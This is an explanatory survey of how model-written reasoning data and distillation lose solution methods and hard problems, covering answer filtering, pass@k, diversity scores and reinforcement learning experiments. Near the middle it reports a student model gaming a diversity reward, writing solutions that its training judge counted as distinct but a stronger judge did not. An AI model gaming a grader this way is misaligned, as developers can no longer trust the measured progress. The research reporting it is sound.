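# Loss of solution methods and rare cases in reasoning data written by language models

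## What model-written reasoning data is and what it can lose

A reasoning trace is a step-by-step solution that a language model writes out, ending in an answer. Developers now train many language models partly on traces that other models wrote. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

The traces replace worked solutions that mathematicians, physicians, lawyers or programmers would otherwise write. Even when the traces are correct, the teacher model may solve every problem of a kind in the same way, or fail to solve the unusual ones. Its student then learns from a narrower range of methods and problems than human work would have provided. How much narrower depends on how the data is made.

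### How developers make the data

Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of building the mathematics dataset in *Nemotron-Math*, which makes it a useful example. They took problems from the public forums Art of Problem Solving, where people discuss competition mathematics, and Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, which lean towards university and research questions. They removed requests for proofs to keep only problems with a final answer that a program could check. About 826,000 problems remained.

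The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It first attempted each problem 16 times at its lowest level of reasoning effort. The team discarded any problem the model solved more than 80 percent of the time as too easy to teach much, which left 347,000 problems.

A model writes a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so two samples for the same problem can differ. The team then drew eight traces per problem in each of six configurations: high, medium and low effort, each with and without Python code. That makes 48 traces per problem, or about 16.7 million in total.

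The next stage was answer filtering, or rejection sampling, which means sampling several traces and keeping only those with the correct final answer. A second model compared each trace's answer with a reference answer, and 7.5 million traces passed. The reference answers came from the forum posts where possible. If a post had no answer, or if all 16 of the teacher's high-effort solutions disagreed with the post's answer, the team used the teacher's majority answer instead. For those problems, a trace counted as correct if it matched the answer the teacher gave most often. Du and colleagues inspected the replaced answers by hand and judged that the forum versions were typically noisy or incomplete.

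Last, the team trained two students from Alibaba's Qwen3 family by supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce given example outputs token by token. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a problem q and a trace y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

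At each position, the student is given the problem and the trace so far, and assigns a probability to the token the teacher wrote next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. Developers often leave the problem's words out of the penalty, as Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) did in *NaturalThoughts*, so that the student learns only from the trace and the answer. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right or whether another method exists, so training pulls the student towards whatever mixture of traces the dataset contains.

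Other projects vary the recipe, mostly in the steps between sampling and training. *CoTranslator* (2026) describes a newer NVIDIA set of 545,431 records that keeps the same answer check but uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the makers of Bespoke-Stratos, a set of about 17,000 traces, compared mathematical answers strictly and ran tests on code. But Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, left answer filtering out of their final recipe. The open data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes 1.2 trillion tokens of unchecked solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems. These are all for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

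### Why models write it instead of experts

People could not produce or grade solutions in those quantities. A simple program can compare final answers, but a trace can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Catching such errors requires step labels, which are judgements of whether individual steps in a solution are correct. Developers use these labels to train process reward models, which grade steps.

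For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators labelled 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Labelling and review took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step and two and a half hours a solution. At that pace, labelling the 7.5 million traces in Nemotron-Math would take almost 19 million hours. Most of those traces are surely quicker to grade than olympiad proofs, but even at ten times the speed, the work would take nearly two million hours.

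Experts' hours are expensive. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of models' advice on how urgently patients need care, paid physicians in the United States $200 an hour. Recruiters advertise $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists who will help train AI systems and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote marking criteria for individual patient encounters at about $29.50 a set, while a model wrote them for two cents a set.

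Experts are also scarce. Mercor, a company that supplies them to AI laboratories, stated an average rate of $86 an hour in January (Fortune, 2026). Later in the year, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reported an average of $111, and Mercor's chief executive said the laboratories' demand was three to four times what the company could supply. He has an interest in that claim, but the rising rate also suggests a shortage. More money would not remove every limit, because once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, the people grading them may need a model's help to find the errors (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

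### Fewer methods and fewer rare problems

If ten people meet and each shakes hands once with every other, there are 45 handshakes. One way to find this is to multiply 10 by 9 and halve the result, because each person shakes nine hands and the product counts every handshake twice. Another is to add up the new handshakes person by person, 9 + 8 + 7 and so on down to 1. These are different solution methods, meaning that their central ideas differ, not just the wording, notation or order of calculation.

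Now suppose the ten people are five couples, and nobody shakes a partner's hand. Halving gives 10 × 8 / 2 = 40. Adding gives 8 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2, also 40. Suppose also that a textbook solves 100 handshake problems of various sizes by both methods, and only five of them involve couples. The couples are a rare case, which is a kind of problem, condition or method that makes up a small share of the real distribution. All such cases together are the distribution's tail.

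A model-written replacement for the textbook could shrink in either of two ways.

| Dataset | Problems | Problems with couples | Methods shown per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human textbook | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| Teacher always halves | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Teacher fails on couples | 95 | 0 | 2 |

The second row keeps every problem, including the rare ones, but loses a whole method. In the third row, both methods remain but the couples are missing. A developer who counts only problems will therefore miss the loss in the second row, and one who counts only methods per problem will miss the loss in the third. Counting different phrasings would catch neither loss, because a teacher can word an explanation of halving in 40 different ways. Differences in how solutions are written, whether or not their methods differ, are called surface variety.

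Both losses can of course happen together. Some methods are useful only on rare problems, and they go when the problems go.

### How pass@k registers a loss

Most evidence on whether a student has become narrower comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Sample n solutions, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

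pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct solution. Say a student writes ten solutions and two are correct. For k = 5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them consist entirely of failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent.

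A shortcut is to compute 1 − 0.8⁵ from the success rate of 20 percent, which gives 67 percent. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased and gives too low an estimate on average. It amounts to drawing from the ten solutions with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

Pass@1 on a benchmark can rise while pass@k at large k falls because each score is an average over many problems. This cannot happen on a single problem, because if each independent sample succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises whenever p rises.

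Suppose eight of ten problems can be solved only by method A and the other two only by method B. A student picks A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and carries out both without mistakes. Its pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56 percent. In 20 samples it will almost certainly try both methods, so its pass@20 is practically 100 percent. If it is then trained on traces that all use A until it never tries B, its pass@1, the usual measure, rises to 80 percent. But its pass@20 falls to 80 percent, because it can no longer solve the two problems that need B. Coverage loss is a fall in pass@k at large k while pass@1 rises or holds steady.

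Pass@k can stay the same when a student loses a solution method. A student that knows only halving, for example, will still answer both kinds of handshake problem correctly. Pass@k drops only on problems that need the missing method, so a steady pass@k is weak evidence that no methods were lost.

### Why the variety is worth keeping

One reason variety matters is repeated sampling. Codex, the early OpenAI programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8 percent of their problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent when they drew 100 samples per problem and counted it as solved if any sample passed its tests. That gain depends on the samples being different, since 100 versions of the same failing idea would all fail. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, therefore rose with the number of samples. For one of their smaller models, it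 was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100.

Reinforcement learning, which often follows fine-tuning, also depends on variety. In the form common for mathematics, the student samples several solutions to a problem, a checker gives each a reward, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Yang and colleagues describe a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every solution fails, every reward equals the mean and the difference is zero, so the student learns nothing about solving that problem. Nor can the student be rewarded for a method it never samples. Li and colleagues therefore value the fine-tuning stage, where a teacher's traces can add ways of reasoning for the student to explore later in reinforcement learning.

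The third use is in grading. A grader trained only on solutions that count handshakes by halving may well mark 8 + 8 + 6 + 6 as a mistake. If developers then use that grader to choose the next batch of training data, they will discard valid solutions that were already scarce.

### Where the process can lose variety

- Collecting problems. A demand for checkable answers shuts out proofs, and a collection can be huge but repetitive: software generated over 80 percent of the mathematics problems behind *K2-Horizon* by set procedures.
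- Removing easy problems. The cut-off depends on what one teacher finds easy, so a rare kind of problem can go because that teacher happens to be good at it.
- Sampling traces. If a teacher uses some method once in 50 attempts, a batch of eight samples will miss it 85 percent of the time.
- Filtering answers. A problem disappears if none of its traces is right, and a method thins out if the teacher often slips when using it.
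- Fine-tuning. The student may favour the commonest method even more heavily than its training data does.
- Repeating the process. When a student becomes the next teacher, its omissions pass into the new data, which is the starting point for the theory of model collapse, the degradation of models over repeated training on model output.

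## How many solution methods model-written solutions contain

Counting solution methods requires deciding whether each pair of solutions to a problem uses the same central idea. Mathematicians can do this for a few dozen problems. For datasets with millions of traces, researchers have mostly used automatic scores that compare the texts, but these scores measure surface differences much better than differences in method. People have made or checked only a few small counts, mostly in competition mathematics.

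### Scores that compare texts

The simplest scores look at overlapping words. Bigram distance takes every pair of neighbouring words in each of two solutions and computes

distance = 1 − (word pairs found in both) / (word pairs found in either)

Self-BLEU measures repetition across a whole set of solutions. It scores each solution by how much of its wording recurs in the others, then averages the scores. A high value means a repetitive set, so researchers usually report one minus Self-BLEU, which is higher when the wording is more varied.

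Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that defines a direction in space, and texts with similar content get similar directions. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. Distinct-Equations, a measure for mathematics, is the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations.

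The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, turns similarities into an effective number of distinct items. For n solutions, fill an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1, where each solution has a similarity of 1 with itself. Divide every entry by n and compute the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set spreads over independent directions. Then

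Vendi score = exp(− Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where an eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing. If all the solutions are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. If no two have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Take four solutions to the handshake problem, two that halve a product and two that add person by person. If the similarity is 1 within a method and 0 between methods, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2, as it should be.

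Real similarities are much less clear-cut. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) computed embedding distances for 8,986 pairs of model-written solutions, where both solutions in each pair answered the same mathematics problem. Most distances were between 0 and 0.04. Suppose four handshake solutions use four different methods, but every pair has a similarity of 0.9 because all four discuss ten people and reach 45. Their Vendi score would be about 1.4. Forty rewordings of the halving solution, also with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, would score about 2.0, even though they all use one method.

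Counting distinct equations can mislead in the same way. One student writes 10 × 9 = 90 and then 90 / 2 = 45, and another writes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. All three equations are different, so Distinct-Equations gives this pair the highest possible score, although both students multiplied 10 by 9 and halved the result.

### Checking the scores against people

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to test such scores. The study chose four pairs of correct model-written solutions for each of 20 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, judged whether the solutions in each pair took the same approach. Two approaches counted as different if they used different mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), set up the problem differently,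 or viewed it differently (such as through coordinates). Each of the 80 pairs received two independent labels.

The two labels agreed for 80 percent of the pairs. Guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, because the team had chosen the pairs so that half shared a method. Agreement was 91 percent in algebra but only 67 percent in geometry and in counting and probability. Any count of methods is also uncertain, because it depends on deciding whether two solutions use the same method.

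Bigram distance and embedding distance did not match the human labels, and the mismatches went in both directions. Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to shared setup text, since correct solutions tend to restate the same conditions, introduce the same variables and present the answer in the same format. They measured this overlap by calculating, for each word in a solution, the share of correct solutions to that problem that contained it, then averaging over the words. The median problem had an overlap of 61.2 percent. On problems with above-median overlap, both distances were much worse at telling different methods apart because little of the text described the method.

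Paraphrase causes the opposite error. The team had solutions rewritten without changing the approach, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These local changes were enough to place two solutions with the same method farther apart than solutions with different methods. Also changing the overall style from wordy to compact had little further effect.

To work at a larger scale, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to group the correct solutions to each problem by method. Early versions of the prompt split the solutions too finely, so in the final version they told the model to merge groups when in doubt. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 85 percent of the 80 pairs. It was reliable in clear cases, differing on only two of the 64 pairs where both annotators had given the same label. On the 16 pairs that had divided the annotators, it matched the team's final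 ruling only six times, which is no better than chance. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85 percent agreement overall.

The next test needed problems that can be solved by several methods. GPT-5.2 proposed four plans for each candidate problem, and a small model tried to carry them out. A problem qualified if at least three distinct plans led to the correct answer. Fewer than 1 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, qualified, compared with 33 percent in MATH and 49 percent in the harder OlympiadBench. So a dataset of easy problems may have little variety in solution methods to lose.

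Lee and colleagues then compared pairs of four-solution sets in three tiers. The two sets contained one and two methods in the first tier, two and three in the second, and three and four in the third. A good score should be higher for the set with more methods. Every score they tried, including Ju and colleagues' measure, which compares summaries of the steps, did well in the first tier and much worse in the other two, whichever of three models had written the solutions. A developer could use a text score to notice that a dataset has shrunk to one method per problem, but it would be unreliable for detecting a drop from four methods to three.

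The judge's groups reflect differences that matter in practice. In another experiment, the team had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, follow the plans. At least one of 16 samples was correct for 81.7 percent of problems when all the samples followed one plan, and for 86.2 percent when they were spread over four plans. The benefit depends on whether a model can carry out the alternatives. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to give three different approaches in one response and compared it with a model that gave one approach in three formats. The first model was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems whose alternative methods it could carry out. On 30 problems whose alternatives it could not carry out, the gain was 3.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

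Newer scores may respond better to the loss of a reasoning path. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, took 90 pairs of traces that reached the same correct answer and gradually replaced the steps of one trace with paraphrases of the other's. By the end, each pair contained a single line of reasoning in two wordings. The Vendi score fell by only 4 percent, and the share of distinct words rose slightly. Their own measure, which detects loops formed when two paths leave the same question and meet at the same answer, fell by 60 percent. The loss was simulated, however, and nobody had labelled whether the original pairs used different methods, so they may have differed only in their details.

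### Fewer methods after reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues also used their judge to find out what reinforcement learning does to the number of methods. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems for 100 steps with Group Relative Policy Optimization, rewarding only correct answers. To measure variety, they sampled 64 solutions to each of 150 problems, kept the correct ones and had GPT-5.2 group them. If there are M correct solutions and nᵢ of them use method i, the expected number of methods among 16 correct solutions is

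methods per 16 = Σᵢ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

Each term is the chance that 16 solutions drawn at random include at least one that uses method i, calculated as in the formula for pass@k. Suppose 62 of 64 correct solutions use one method and the other two use a second method. A draw of 16 always includes the first method and includes the second 44 percent of the time, so the terms add up to 1.44. The measure therefore falls as a method becomes rare, well before the method disappears.

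The number of solution methods fell from 2.302 before training to 1.786 after. Three further runs with different random seeds averaged 1.707, and a run of 200 steps ended at 1.450. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the number in the original run fell from 2.129 to 1.791. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model started with fewer methods and lost fewer, going from 1.956 to 1.761.

Over the same training, the smaller model's pass@1 on OlympiadBench rose from 15.2 to 27.8 percent, and its pass@32 rose from 60.3 to 64.4 percent. Someone tracking only pass@k would have seen no loss of coverage, even though the number of solution methods fell.

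These results concern reinforcement learning, but they also matter for distillation because developers usually choose teacher models that have already been trained this way. If that training narrowed the range of solution methods a teacher uses, its traces would contain fewer methods too. Lee and colleagues trained only small models, and only briefly, so the size of the effect in a strong teacher is unknown.

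Several research groups have tried to preserve variety by rewarding it. Lee and colleagues tested rewards for greater embedding distance, less overlap in wording and different equations, as well as a reward based on the judge's own count of methods. The accuracy figures below are percentages on OlympiadBench, and the last column comes from GPT-5.2's grouping.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Methods per 16 correct solutions |
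|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.302 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.786 |
| Added reward for embedding distance | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.853 |
| Added reward for different wording | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.519 |
| Added reward for different equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.884 |
| Added reward from a model judge | 29.7 | 65.0 | 1.426 |

None of the rewards restored the number of methods to its starting level. The rewards for embedding distance and equations did slightly better than ordinary training, but the differences were within the variation between random seeds. In the 7-billion-parameter model, all three text-based rewards left fewer methods than ordinary training did. But the rewards for wording and equations had kept up the scores they targeted. Lee and colleagues found that about four fifths of the rise in the wording score between steps 25 and 100 came from greater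 variation among solutions that used the same method.

The last row of the table is the most discouraging, because that training rewarded variety in methods directly. GPT-5.2 would have been too expensive to run throughout training, so the team used an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters as the judge. It grouped the correct solutions to each problem by method, and every solution in a group of size n earned a bonus of 1/√n. Each group therefore earns √n, and for a given number of groups the total is highest when they are equal in size. For example, eight solutions earn about 3.6 in total if they are split seven to one between two methods, and 4 if they are split evenly.

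With the bonus, the number of methods fell further than under ordinary training, dropping 38 percent from its starting value by GPT-5.2's count but only 18 percent by the Qwen judge's. The student had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge put in separate groups but GPT-5.2 did not. Two other formulas for the bonus had much the same result.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human annotations to recognise when two responses have the same meaning. They then multiplied each solution's reward for correctness by a measure of how many other samples differed from it. On competition mathematics, this raised both pass@1 and pass@k above ordinary training. But they measured variety by pass@k and did not count methods. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge's bonus also raised pass@1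 and pass@32 slightly above ordinary training, even though the number of methods fell. The higher pass@k is therefore weak evidence that Li and colleagues' classifier kept methods from being lost.

### People and models on the same competition problems

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest comparison with human solutions. They chose 80 problems from the AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, which are American school competitions, and collected the solutions people posted on Art of Problem Solving. Human coders grouped the solutions to each problem by their decisive step, ignoring differences in algebra, order or explanation. They found 217 methods, an average of 2.7 per problem. Two people independently coded 30 of the problems and agreed 93 percent of the time on whether a given method was present.

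One of the problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One solution counts the arrangements of all nine cubes, since each tower of eight becomes exactly one such arrangement when the leftover cube is placed on top. That gives 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another solution counts the towers for each possible colour of the leftover cube and adds 280 + 420 + 560. GPT-5.4 instead started with all 3⁸ ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that use too many of some colour. The coders classed this as a variation on the second method because it also works through cases, though another mathematician might well have called it a third method. Such decisions affect the totals for both models and people.

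Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They asked each model to solve every problem and, separately, to give multiple distinct strategies for it. When asked only to solve the problems, the models answered between 95 and 100 percent of them correctly. The request for multiple strategies produced most of the material for the count. Two models matched the 924 resulting strategies to the human methods, and people settled the 184 cases in which the two disagreed. In a sample of the cases where the two models agreed, people chose the same method 85 percent of the time.

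| Source | Valid methods | Of the 217 human methods | Share of human methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Art of Problem Solving | 217 | 217 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 46.1% |
| All four models | 225 | 175 | 80.6% |

Every model solved nearly every problem when asked for one solution, but gave fewer methods than the human collection contains. Some of Claude's shortfall comes from failed problems, since it solved 76 when asked for one solution and only 69 when asked for several. The other three models solved at least 77 in both conditions, so failed problems explain very little of their shortfall.

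Together, the four models found 175 of the 217 methods in the human collection and missed 42. They also found 50 valid methods that the human collection lacked, which brought their total to 225. A student trained on all four models' solutions would therefore be trained on about as many methods as one trained on the forum's. Most of the methods would be the same, but roughly a fifth of each collection is absent from the other.

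The difference depends on the branch of mathematics. In combinatorics, the models together produced 52 valid methods and people produced 43. In probability, the counts were 48 and 39. In geometry, the models produced 45 methods to people's 53 and missed 15 of the human ones. In algebra, the two were nearly even, and the models recovered 36 of 37 human methods. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Human solutions made more use of auxiliary constructions, symmetry, angle chasing and invariants (quantities that stay fixed while other things change), whereas models more often broke a problem into explicit symbolic operations. The differences in that comparison were clear but moderate.

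Some of the 50 additional methods are known techniques that nobody had posted under the problem. One problem asks for the probability that someone who moves one step right for heads and one step left for tails will reach position 4 within eight tosses. The four human methods all enumerate sequences in some way. Gemini instead used a standard technique in probability, reflecting the rest of each path once it reached 4. This pairs the successful paths that finish below 4 with those that finish above it. Nine sequences finish above 4 and 28 finish exactly there, so 2 × 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 sequences succeed. The forum had only one method for 13 of the 80 problems, and 15 of the 50 additions belong to those 13.

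### How fair the comparison is

Yang and colleagues compared one response from each model with forum pages built up over years by many contributors, each of whom had a reason to add something the others had missed. No single person wrote all 217 methods, and there is no figure for how many a typical strong contestant would produce if asked for several on the spot. The count therefore shows that a model's single response contains fewer methods than a community's record, but not whether a model produces fewer than a person would.

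More sampling closes some of the gap. Yang and colleagues ran 20 of the problems, with 55 human methods between them, two more times.

| Model | Human methods after one run | After two runs | After three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 36 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 27 | 30 |

DeepSeek gained ten methods over the two reruns, so its first response contained far fewer methods than it could produce. The third run added much less than the second for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, and even Gemini reached only 71 percent of the human methods. Three runs are too few to say where the totals would level off. This matters a lot for training data, because a developer may sample dozens of traces per problem.

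Other features of the test favour the models. The competition problems and their solutions are public, so the models may have seen these methods in training. More importantly, Yang and colleagues asked for several distinct strategies, whereas a developer building a dataset usually asks simply for a solution, many times. A model that can list three methods on request may use the same one in almost every ordinary sample. The count is therefore closer to an upper estimate of how many methods the same number of ordinary responses would contain.

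The models are also out of date, as all four developers have since released newer ones. More capable models might use more methods, since a method is only useful to a model that can carry it out. But more of the same reinforcement learning might reduce the number, as it did in the small models that Lee and colleagues trained. The four models in the table are little help in predicting which will happen, because their accuracy on single solutions was nearly the same while their counts ranged from 110 to 184.

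### Methods in an actual training set

Ju and colleagues examined Guha and colleagues' OpenThoughts3, a dataset that developers use. It contains 53,125 mathematics problems with 16 model-written solutions each. Ju and colleagues started with 10,000 of these problems. They dropped problems whose solutions averaged more than 14,000 tokens, removed solutions that stopped without a clear answer, and kept the problems that still had at least ten solutions. About 1,600 problems remained.

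A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters then summarised every solution in three to five steps, read all the summaries for a problem, and decided whether they contained at least two different methods. It was instructed to ignore differences such as the order of calculation, or solving a pair of equations by substitution instead of elimination. For 58 percent of the problems, the student had ten or more solutions to imitate, but they all followed essentially one method and differed only in wording and calculations.

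That percentage is rough. The summaries are so short that they may leave out a real difference, and nobody checked whether the solutions were correct, because the dataset has no reference answers. The result also depends on the judge's instructions. In a separate test on 100 of the problems, Ju and colleagues used several measures to pick the two most different solutions to each problem, and a judge with looser instructions then decided whether the two differed in method. The judge found different methods in 27 percent of random pairs, 40 percent of pairs picked by embedding distance, and 53 percent of pairs picked by the team's own measure. So at least 53 percent of those problems had two methods under the looser instructions, compared with only 42 percent of the whole set under the stricter ones.

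There is also no human baseline. A problem may have only one sensible method, and then 16 solutions that all use it leave no method out. Lee and colleagues found at least three workable methods for only a third of MATH problems, so a lack of alternative methods could account for a good part of the 58 percent. Dropping problems with long solutions probably also raised the figure, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions and more available methods.

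On the other hand, the remaining 42 percent includes any problem with two methods, however uneven the split. A problem would count as varied if fifteen solutions used one method and only one used another. A student trained on those solutions would get one example of the second method for every fifteen of the first.

### Beyond competition mathematics

Programming is well suited to repeating these counts because many tasks have several well-known algorithms and tests can confirm that each one works. *DivAlgo* (2026) aims to estimate the number of distinct algorithms in model-written code. It computes the Vendi score using a similarity measure trained to compare algorithms, which avoids the main weakness of text embeddings. The study examines how many algorithms one model produces for a task, how much different models overlap, and whether models can follow the strategies that people chose.

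The counts by Lee, Yang, Ju and their colleagues all use mathematics problems with a final answer, so their percentages should not be applied to written proofs or scientific problems. A proof has no final number to check, so anyone counting methods would have to check that each argument is valid before judging whether it is different. In science, the choice of method may also include the choice of model, approximation or experiment, and the definition that Lee and colleagues gave their annotators does not cover these.

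## How keeping only correct answers removes hard problems and rare methods

Most developers discard traces with wrong answers before training a student on them. This removes many mistakes, but a teacher makes most of its mistakes on hard problems and with methods it handles badly, so the filter also leaves fewer examples of those problems and methods.

### How problems disappear

Suppose a teacher solves a problem with probability p and writes n independent traces for it. On average, np traces have the right answer and pass the filter. If all n are wrong, the problem drops out of the dataset, and the chance of that is

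P(problem disappears) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 traces per problem, the results are as follows.

| Teacher's success rate | Traces kept on average | Chance that the problem disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.8 | practically 0 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 2% | 0.32 | 72% |

Suppose the teacher writes 16 traces for each of 100 problems, and it solves 90 easy problems 80 percent of the time and ten hard ones 2 percent of the time. Keeping only correct answers leaves about 1,152 traces for the easy problems and three for the hard ones, so the hard problems' share of the traces falls from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. Counting only problems would hide this loss, because about 93 of the 100 still have at least one trace.

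Sampling more attempts per problem keeps more hard problems in the data, but they remain underrepresented. The teacher needs 149 attempts at a hard problem to have a 95 percent chance of writing at least one correct trace. With that many attempts at every problem, it writes about 119 correct traces for each easy problem and about three for each hard one. Keeping the same small number of traces for every problem would even this out, but only among problems with at least one correct trace.

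Du and colleagues reduced this imbalance by removing easy problems from Nemotron-Math. They also replaced some forum answers with the teacher's majority answer, which keeps problems that would otherwise be lost but trains models on a wrong answer whenever the forum answer was correct.

### How methods become rarer

The same arithmetic applies to the methods used on a single problem. Let qᵢ be the share of traces that use method i, and aᵢ the chance that such a trace reaches the right answer. Then

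share of method i after filtering = qᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼaⱼ

The denominator is the teacher's overall success rate on the problem. A method's share therefore rises if its accuracy is above that rate and falls if it is below.

Suppose the teacher uses one method in 90 percent of its traces and gets the right answer in 80 percent of those. It uses a second method in the other 10 percent and gets the right answer in 40 percent of those. Correct traces that use the first method then make up 72 percent of all traces, and correct traces that use the second make up 4 percent. Keeping only correct traces therefore cuts the second method's share from 10 percent to 4/76, or about 5 percent. If the teacher writes 16 traces, the chance that none uses the second method is 19 percent before filtering and 52 percent after it.

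Filtering can also make a rare method more common. If the second method succeeded 90 percent of the time and the first 60 percent, the second method's share would rise from 10 to 14 percent. A symmetry argument that avoids a long calculation might gain share this way, because it has fewer steps that could go wrong.

It is unclear which case is more common. Reinforcement learning makes a teacher's successful methods more frequent, so the methods that stay rare are probably those the teacher carries out less well. This is a guess, and the filtering experiments described below show how filtering affects problems and accuracy, but none of them counted solution methods.

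### Giving hard problems more attempts

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of problems in MetaMathQA, then a leading public mathematics dataset. Its makers had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write new solutions to the training problems in MATH, which are graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Level 5 was the largest group in the original collection, but 51.1 percent of its problems had no new solution that passed the filter, and the rest supplied only 10.5 percent of the new solutions.

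Models have improved since then, so few MATH problems would disappear today, but the effect now appears in harder problems. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) found that their teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, produced far fewer working solutions to hard competitive programming problems than to easy and medium ones, so they drew extra samples for about 4,500 hard problems.

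Tong and colleagues had the same idea earlier and tested it more systematically. Their teacher, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, could solve about 90 percent of a set of MATH test problems at least once in 100 or so attempts, and over 99 percent with enough attempts. Correct traces for most hard problems were therefore within reach. The team tried two rules for collecting them:

- Uniform: sample each problem until it has 40 correct traces.
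- Prop2Diff: measure a problem's difficulty by the share of the teacher's attempts that fail, and collect correct traces in proportion, up to 192 for the hardest. A problem that the teacher fails a quarter of the time gets about 48, and every problem gets at least one.

Both rules capped the number of attempts the teacher made at each problem. Each rule yielded about 590,000 traces for problems from MATH and GSM8K. The team also built a comparison dataset of the same size by giving every problem the same number of attempts. The table shows each student's average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

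| Student | Equal attempts | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Prop2Diff added 4.5 points for the two weaker students and about one point for the stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger students had already learned most of what they could from these problems, and needed new problems more than new solutions. With Prop2Diff, all four students scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on the easy problems in GSM8K.

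Guaranteeing every problem at least one trace in the equal-attempts dataset kept hard problems from being dropped, but barely changed accuracy on MATH. In small Prop2Diff datasets, however, guaranteeing one trace for each easy problem raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 8 points.

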